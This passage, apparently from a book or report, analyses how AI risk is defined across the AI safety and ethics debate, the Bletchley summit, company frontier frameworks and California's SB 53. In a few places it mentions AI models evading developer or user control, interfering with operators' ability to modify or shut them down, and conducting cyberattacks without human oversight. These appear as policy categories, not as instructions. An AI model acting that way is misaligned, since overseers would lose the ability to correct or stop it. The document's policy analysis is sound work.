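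System A would have qualified easily. Each wrongful rejection costs an individual $1,000, which is an economic loss whether or not the rejection is discriminatory, and the government had named employment screening as one of its main interests. If the $100 billion of property destroyed in System B's attack belonged to companies and public utilities, its destruction would not have counted as damage to an individual's property. Only the injuries and losses that people suffered as a result would have counted as harm.

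Courts never had to resolve such questions because the bill never became law. It had been in committee since April 2023, according to the Parliament of Canada's record of the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. It lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What's Next After AIDA?*).

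## The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics over which risks count (from 2023)

Researchers began to argue in public about which harms deserved attention while legislators in Europe and Canada were deciding which harms their laws should cover. People in AI safety mostly study failures and misuse of capable systems, unlike AI ethics researchers. For years each community could use "risk" in its own way, because few outsiders followed either. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave both a much larger audience.

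### Two statements and a reply

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on existential risk, published a letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, take all our jobs or replace us, and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also said that the larger a system's possible effects, the more confident its developers should have to be that it was safe.

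The first work cited in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models. (The title describes such models as stringing together likely words without understanding them.) Its authors replied on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by one of them, Timnit Gebru. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

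The criticism that the letter addressed "none" of AI's current harms was too strong. The signatories asked about propaganda and job losses, and they wanted developers to be legally liable for harm. But they did not mention discrimination or the people paid to filter disturbing material out of chatbots' answers. They also listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. DAIR objected that eugenics has already done great harm and hasn't stopped.

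Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. "Risk" here means the outcome, extinction. The statement doesn't include a probability, cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

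According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble acknowledged a wide range of important and urgent risks but said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The press release added that the world also had to deal with AI's existing harms. The sentence itself included neither point, and it compared the risk of extinction with pandemics but not with harms such as biased hiring tools.

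### Bletchley and two senses of "existential"

Britain invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first international summit on AI safety. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, acknowledged that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. It suggested defining the term broadly as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from one person to the whole world. The harm could be physical, psychological or economic.

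The agenda was much narrower and concentrated on misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Officials thought that other international bodies and national governments could deal better with misinformation, bias and mass automation. System A's wrongful rejections are an economic harm, so they counted as a safety problem under the officials' definition, but only system B's cyberattack belonged on the agenda.

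There was a case for this, since the summit had room for about 100 people and other forums already existed. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that those forums mostly covered other aspects of AI or consisted of richer countries, whereas Britain had also invited China, Kenya and Nigeria.

Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reported that more than 100 civil society organisations had written to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to complain that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, one of the signatories, the organisations also objected to speculation about "remote" existential risks from systems built by the same companies that were trying to shape the rules. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met separately at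 the British Library.

Even the word "frontier" was contentious. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" a moving target that kept existing models out of regulation. He was right about the definition that four AI companies adopted in July, which covered only models that *exceed* the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, so no model already on sale could meet it. The British government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" those abilities, which includes the best current models but still excludes a simple hiring tool.

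On the summit's first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech at the US embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She acknowledged that people often used "existential threats" for AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons. She then described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people affected or their families, and whether disinformation was not existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her staff had planned for the speech to define AI safety, and a White House official's background note,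 reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists this among the speech's three goals.

In Bostrom's terms, Harris kept the intensity of an existential harm but dropped its scope. A patient who loses his treatment may die, and humanity's survival is no comfort to him. This is a fair point in a speech but a poor definition. Almost any serious harm is existential for somebody, so the word would no longer help an official decide which harm to deal with first.

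The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the conclusions of that day's discussions, contains both senses of "risk". One group concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", although nobody could rule it out for future ones. Another concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Both conclusions can be true only because the groups used "existential" to mean different things.

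In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union recognised significant risks in everyday areas such as employment, housing and justice, and called bias and privacy critically important. But they used the phrase "particular safety risks" only for the frontier of AI, where they saw potential for "catastrophic" harm.

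### From "safety" to "security"

People soon also disputed whether "AI safety" should cover both kinds of harm. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. Yudkowsky wanted different names for the different problems of keeping AIs from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AIs lend fairly. He also suspected that people who studied bias were widening the term to end work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an "AI Bill of Rights", replied that "safety" had always had a broad meaning and that Britain was trying to narrow it.

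Neither history is quite right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counted a broken vase as an accident in 2016, so the term "AI safety" was never reserved for extinction. But Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade it was used by a small group worried about catastrophes, while researchers on bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields.

The practical argument for separate names is better than the historical one. Albergotti points out that nobody expects the American agency for workplace safety to also prevent discrimination and retrain dismissed workers. The comparison works because the United States has another agency for discrimination at work. If an AI safety institute left out bias, somebody else would have to take it on, and the critics of Bletchley doubted that this would happen.

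Albergotti also reported a worry that if "safety" came to include content moderation and the diversity of generated images, conservatives might dismiss all safety work, including work on bioweapons, as "woke AI".

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The old institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The department wanted the new center to study "demonstrable" risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

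"Security" in the British name means national security and protection from crime. Khlaaf's engineers use the word more narrowly, for protecting a system from attackers. The new British remit clearly covers system B's cyberattack but not system A's rejections, even if those fall mostly on a minority. The changes are consistent with the political worry that Albergotti reported, but a broad definition of safety may not have caused them, since both countries had also changed governments since Bletchley.

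A more cynical explanation is that everybody defines AI risk to suit themselves. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that countries now compete to define the risk. When Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, Dong writes, they make their own companies look indispensable to controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthiness, which suits their experience as regulators, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies similarly emphasise the dangers that their own research addresses.

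The description of the United States was already out of date in September 2025, because the US government had removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute three months earlier. Dong's broader claim is plausible, but a motive for stressing a danger isn't evidence that the danger is unreal.

### The distraction argument

DAIR called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the result that critics fear as "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future dangers. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

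1. Money, researchers, news coverage and legislators' time are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction attract a larger share of them.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to harms that people already suffer.
4. Those harms therefore last longer, mostly for people who are already disadvantaged.
5. Nothing the warnings achieve is worth that cost.

Someone who counts 100 trillion future people can accept the first four steps but reject the last on moral grounds. The main factual disagreement is about step 3, which fails if the warnings attract attention and money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI.

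A smaller share of funding is also easy to confuse with a smaller amount. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million a year on discrimination by AI and $2 million on catastrophic risks. Alarmed by the letters, it raises its AI budget to $30 million and gives $10 million to work on discrimination. The share for that work has fallen from 80% to 33%, but its funding has risen by $2 million a year.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested step 3 for public concern. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.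 In general, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, that the public stops worrying about bias once it hears about extinction. But a respondent can be very concerned about both dangers at once, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which witnesses to hear. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. The letters' most important readers were probably ministers and donors, and a survey of the public can't show how they behaved.

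The evidence on money and legislation is patchier. The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument, because the organisers had few seats and devoted the agenda to frontier risks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI partly fits it too. CSIS describes the order as sprawling but specific about only a few subjects, including biosecurity.

On the other side, Harris announced during the summit that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination. During this dispute, the EU added duties for the most capable general-purpose models to its AI Act and kept hiring tools on the high-risk list. Nobody knows what donors or legislators would have done without the warnings, so these cases can't refute step 3, but they do show that new attention to catastrophic risk doesn't always mean fewer rules or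 less money to address other harms.

The campaigners also widened their focus. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice proposed American policies for both "present harms and emerging threats". The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns about companies that replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. DAIR had criticised the 2023 letter for leaving out this concentration of power.

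DAIR also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to treat software as an agent, when the responsibility belongs to those who build it. This doesn't depend on limited resources. If system A turns away a qualified applicant, the seller would much rather read that "the AI" made a mistake than that the company sold a faulty product. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't address this objection, since people may worry about bias as much as before and still blame the wrong party. However, the pause letter's signatories had asked for legal liability, which is a way of holding builders responsible.

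### The complaint that justice is hard to specify

AI ethics researchers face the opposite complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". An engineer who asks how to improve a model may get criticism of the society that uses it. Calls for justice or inclusivity may be morally important, but they don't specify what to change in the model or its training.

Suppose someone tells the developer of system A to make it just. The developer can test whether the system wrongly rejects people at the same rate in each group, or whether it passes the same proportion of each group. As the COMPAS case showed, somebody has to choose between such measures, and the word "just" doesn't determine which. Making that choice is harder than writing the measures down.

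The complaint also applies to AI safety. The organisers of the Bletchley summit wanted advanced systems to be aligned with "our values and intentions", but an engineer can learn no more from that phrase than from "just". The pause letter's signatories wanted systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" and left developers and outside experts to work out what that would require.

AI ethics researchers also make some concrete requests, although not to engineers. DAIR wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. An official could check whether a company had complied without settling what justice means. Some critics think that nobody should build a particular system at all, which is clear advice, though awkward for the developer who has to build it.

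### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller suspect that these disagreements help keep safety and ethics researchers apart, and they tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

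Roytburg and Miller examine a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each. They report that 83.1% of collaborations in the network are between people in the same camp, and conclude that the division is structural. Such a division seems odd, though, when 51% of these authors have worked on both sides, compared with 27% who have worked only on safety and 22% only on ethics.

The counting method may be part of the answer. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, both lower than the overall 83.1%. If all three percentages covered every collaboration in the network, mixed authors would take part in fewer than 4% of them, despite being half of the authors. The overall figure therefore probably leaves out most of the mixed authors' collaborations, or counts two mixed authors as members of the same camp. The paper doesn't explain which.

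The choice of keywords also affects how papers are classified. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about the transparency of AI could easily match both. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a study of gender bias might count as mixed because it mentions validation. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers and agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time, but it was used only to filter papers, and the camp labels still came from the keywords.

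Errors of this kind make authors look more mixed than they are, so the real division could be sharper. But co-authors share their paper's keywords, so two people who have only ever published together always get the same label, which inflates the 83.1% figure. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes this similarity between co-authors, so the comparison can't correct for it.

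They also counted the co-authorship steps between pairs of researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, which suggests some separation. However, only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected in five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The two camps therefore seem to overlap despite some separation.

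### What the papers discuss

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety up to July 2025. (Kasirzadeh also proposed the "accumulative" path to existential catastrophe.) The 1,775 ethics papers come from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no exclusive peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Grouping papers by source avoids the problems of sorting by keyword, but it puts a safety paper in the ethics group if it appeared at an ethics conference.

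A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measured how far the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. "Integration" measured how far it combined the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
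| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused to discuss them. Someone who has found a faster way to test image-recognition software may have no reason to discuss racial justice, and a study of credit scoring needn't mention superintelligence. The 95.4% figure shows that papers rarely discuss the dispute, but it doesn't measure how many researchers are avoiding it.

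The counts for the small categories are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare categories. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, so the final figures partly reflect how convincing those explanations were. The check also included only 100 papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of all such papers, it missed about 67, which would increase the 163 papers in the rare categories by roughly 40%.

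Few papers in either field were openly hostile to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%) as confrontational. Some of these ethics papers argue that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that real systems often lack. More safety papers than ethics papers tried to bridge the two fields (38 and 21). These figures leave out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where researchers presumably argue more freely.

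Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, examined what the 163 papers said about particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions it recorded, about 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions, and only 1.36% rejected it. Nobody has checked these labels independently, but they suggest that researchers who discuss both fields disagree more about emphasis and conditions than about whether the dangers exist.

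The two fields do study different dangers. Words about racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against a decision appear almost only in the ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risks, software bugs and hidden "backdoors" in models appear almost only in the safety papers. Much of the safety research is about making systems reliable and hard to attack, which is a long way from the extinction that the 2023 statements made famous. The fields also share several subjects, although they ask different questions about them:

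| Shared subject | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Can people understand a decision about them and act on it? | Can developers monitor and control the model? |
| Benchmarks | Do they measure fair outcomes? | Do they reveal failures, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Governance | Who is liable? | Is the system robust throughout its life? |
| Training data | Did anyone consent, and is the material legal? | Has the model memorised it or learned to generalise? |
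| Conditions that differ from training | Does the system become less fair? | Does it perform worse? |

System A could fail as described in the last row if it were trained on one year's applicants and then judged a different set the next year. An ethics researcher would look for a gap between groups, while a safety researcher would look for a rise in the error rate, and either could miss what the other found.

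A safeguard can also reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods that made a language model less toxic also biased its predictions against marginalised groups. They want researchers from both fields to study such conflicts together. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

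## Catastrophe thresholds in company policies and laws (from 2023)

While researchers and governments argued about which risks counted, the companies building the most capable AI models wrote their own risk policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a Preparedness Framework, which described how it would protect against "catastrophic risks". California, New York and Illinois have since put similar ideas into law.

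Each of these texts covers only harm above some very large size and leaves smaller harm to other policies and laws, so its definition of risk is catastrophe-based. None of them ranks risks by expected loss. The EU AI Act's general definition of risk is harm-based, because it covers harm to people or their rights at any scale.

A threshold can be drawn as a vertical line on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which gives the probability of losing at least a given amount. If a lawmaker sets the threshold at $1 billion, only losses of at least that size count. In a normal year, system A, the hiring tool, causes losses far below $1 billion. System B, the general-purpose model, could cross the threshold because its only possible loss is a $100 billion cyberattack, even though its expected loss is no greater than system A's.

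### What three companies count as catastrophic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it has other measures for smaller harms. The definition may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

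A danger of that size doesn't automatically get OpenAI's closest attention. The company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe in the sense above.
4. The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI.
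5. People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Because the second concerns the state of testing, a danger that nobody can yet measure goes on a separate list for further research, however bad the harm would be. The fifth makes it hard for slow damage to qualify. Kasirzadeh's gradual path to collapse would count only if someone could show that the damage was beyond repair.

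OpenAI's 2023 framework also covered persuasion. The company dropped it in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to the old framework's top level for persuasion, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could surely do large-scale damage, so the size of the possible harm can't be the whole reason for dropping persuasion. Persuasion probably fails the criteria because its effects are slow and hard to measure.

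Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most serious harm that advanced AI might do, for example by threatening humanity's existence or causing a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the phrase in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. The company can therefore call the same event catastrophic in a report to California but not under its own policy. The policy is more specific about new biological and chemical weapons, where it addresses events at least as bad as COVID-19.

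In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a warning level for harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The level refers to expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no number. The word "expected" makes probability part of the definition, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of the harm leave out. Google DeepMind also extended its framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

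### A capability level in place of a probability

A company that has decided how much harm is catastrophic still has to decide when to act. AI has not yet caused harm on the scale OpenAI describes, so there are no past cases to count. Companies instead look for AI abilities that would make such harm possible.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, which is a specific route from an ability to severe harm. It then writes down what an AI model would have to be able to do to open that route, and designs tests for it. A model that crosses the lower threshold, "High", significantly increases an existing danger. A model that crosses the upper threshold, "Critical", creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In shortened form, the thresholds are:

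| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
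| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| What OpenAI must do | Keep the model secure, and for the first two rows add safeguards against misuse before release | Add safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

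None of these entries is a probability. The chance of a catastrophe depends on ability, but also on whether anybody tries to use it and whether the safeguards hold. A simple version of the calculation is:

annual probability of harm = *a* × *f* × *s*

Here *a* is the chance that a user, or the model itself, attempts an attack, *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt, and *s* is the chance that the attack then succeeds. A capability level is mostly evidence about *s*. Suppose that two models are both at the Critical level and that *s* is 50% for each. One is available only to a few vetted testers, with *a* at 1 in 1,000 and *f* at 1 in 10, so the annual probability of harm is 1 in 20,000. The other is open to everyone without safeguards, so *a* and *f* are both close to 1 and the probability is about 50%. The second model is 10,000 times as likely to cause harm even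 though both are at the same level.

OpenAI considers the other factors later, when it assesses how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic similarly promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without giving a figure for what was acceptable.

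Levels have the advantage that a company can apply them when nobody has a sound estimate of probability. In August 2026, OpenAI had promising but incomplete test results for Astra, which it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the level. Neither the pause nor the classification required an estimate of how likely an attack was.

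OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, says that it has generally treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't show that they were under it. The company also regards a single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, since better tools may reveal more. This precautionary approach suits what Knight called uncertainty, but it means that a company will sometimes put expensive safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

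Some thresholds are also far removed from any harm. Both companies have one for faster AI research, which doesn't hurt anyone in itself. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic reasons that research this fast could quickly bring on every other danger. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about future models, and testing the current one can't confirm it.

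OpenAI proposed going further in this direction in November 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), the company wants leading developers to agree on thresholds for general intelligence and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest equivalent to an IQ score, perhaps combined with other tests. It accepts that such scores don't guarantee people can control a model. A score for general intelligence would be an even weaker substitute for a probability than the existing levels, which at least specify what could go wrong.

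### What a model adds to existing danger

"Marginal risk" is the risk that a model adds to what is already available. A chatbot that explains something dangerous may add little risk if every university library has the same explanation. OpenAI's "net new" criterion is a test of marginal risk. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons also counts only help that novices couldn't get from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is based on a comparison with, for example, a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

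Those dates matter because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose that without AI the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1% a year, and that ten companies release models one after another, each raising it by 0.2 percentage points. Every company can truthfully claim to have added very little, but together they have tripled the risk to 3%. If each company had to compare its model with the tools of 2021, the tenth would have to count the dangerous abilities that its model shares with the previous nine.

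The problem is worse if the ten models are interchangeable. An attacker who loses access to one can switch to another, so withdrawing any single model would make no one safer. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, even though together the companies are responsible for the whole increase in risk.

Anthropic changed its policy because of a similar problem. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

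The argument is reasonable for one company, but all of its competitors can make it too, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic has set conditions on its own use of the argument. When risk across the industry is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits, and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve. The company also promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk. These conditions make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't cap the total risk.

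### California's definition, clause by clause

GovAI reports that company policies like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The first of the state laws was California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

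The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the Act. Because the definition covers more than release, a model that never leaves the company's computers can pose a catastrophic risk.

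The Act uses the words "foreseeable and material" where a formula would use a probability, but it doesn't define them. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes the scenarios nobody thought of, which Kaplan and Garrick deliberately included. "Material" could exclude any very unlikely event, or only events that are unimportant once their size is taken into account. When American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material to investors, they weigh both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion might well be material. California's courts don't have to apply the test, however, and if they considered probability alone, the same risk might not be material.

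Under the Act, a model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. For example, if a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help, the terrorist is also a cause. One of the Act's exclusions covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This seems to repeat the definition, but it may reassure developers whose models are small components of other companies' products.

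The threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so an incident that paralyses 51 people and kills nobody is large enough. Property can be tangible or intangible. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lost wages are not clearly property damage either.

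The requirement of a "single incident" raises the same problem as probability did under the EU Act, since the answer depends on what the analyst counts as one event. If a model broke into 600 companies over six months and stole $2 million from each, a prosecutor could call the $1.2 billion theft one incident, and the developer could call it 600.

The **listed kinds of conduct** are:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
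- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however much damage it does. The Act's definition also leaves out ordinary malfunctions. If a frontier model that helps run a power grid makes an unintentional error and 60 hospital patients die, there are enough deaths to meet the threshold. But the possibility of that accident is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, because the model has not attacked anybody, committed murder or escaped control.

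Two more exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military uses, and information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The second is a marginal-risk test, but a company can excuse its model only by pointing to a source such as a textbook, not to a competitor's chatbot. The companies behind the ten interchangeable models in the earlier example therefore couldn't use each other's models as an excuse.

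The Act does not stop a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them. It must also summarise its assessments and make no materially misleading statements about the risk. Each company therefore decides for itself which capabilities are a warning of the harm defined in the Act.

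OpenAI's response shows that the size of the harm may have little effect on those decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document uses California's threshold of $1 billion in damage, while the older one uses hundreds of billions. But both define their top two levels for cyberattacks in almost the same words, so a model that reaches one of those levels under one document will also reach it under the other.

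### From 100 people to 50

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a disaster, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

SB 53 began with a higher casualty figure. A July 2025 analysis from the same committee, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the threshold as more than 100 people. By September it was more than 50. That change widened the definition, whereas most of the others narrowed the bill:

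| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Independent audits | From 2030, under the committee's amendments | None |

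Together, the changes made it easier for some attacks to qualify and harder for others. An attack that killed 60 people would have fallen short in July but could qualify in September. Twenty linked attacks that killed ten people each would have qualified in July as one scheme, but in September only if they could be treated as one incident. The committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but its list of changes omits the new casualty figure.

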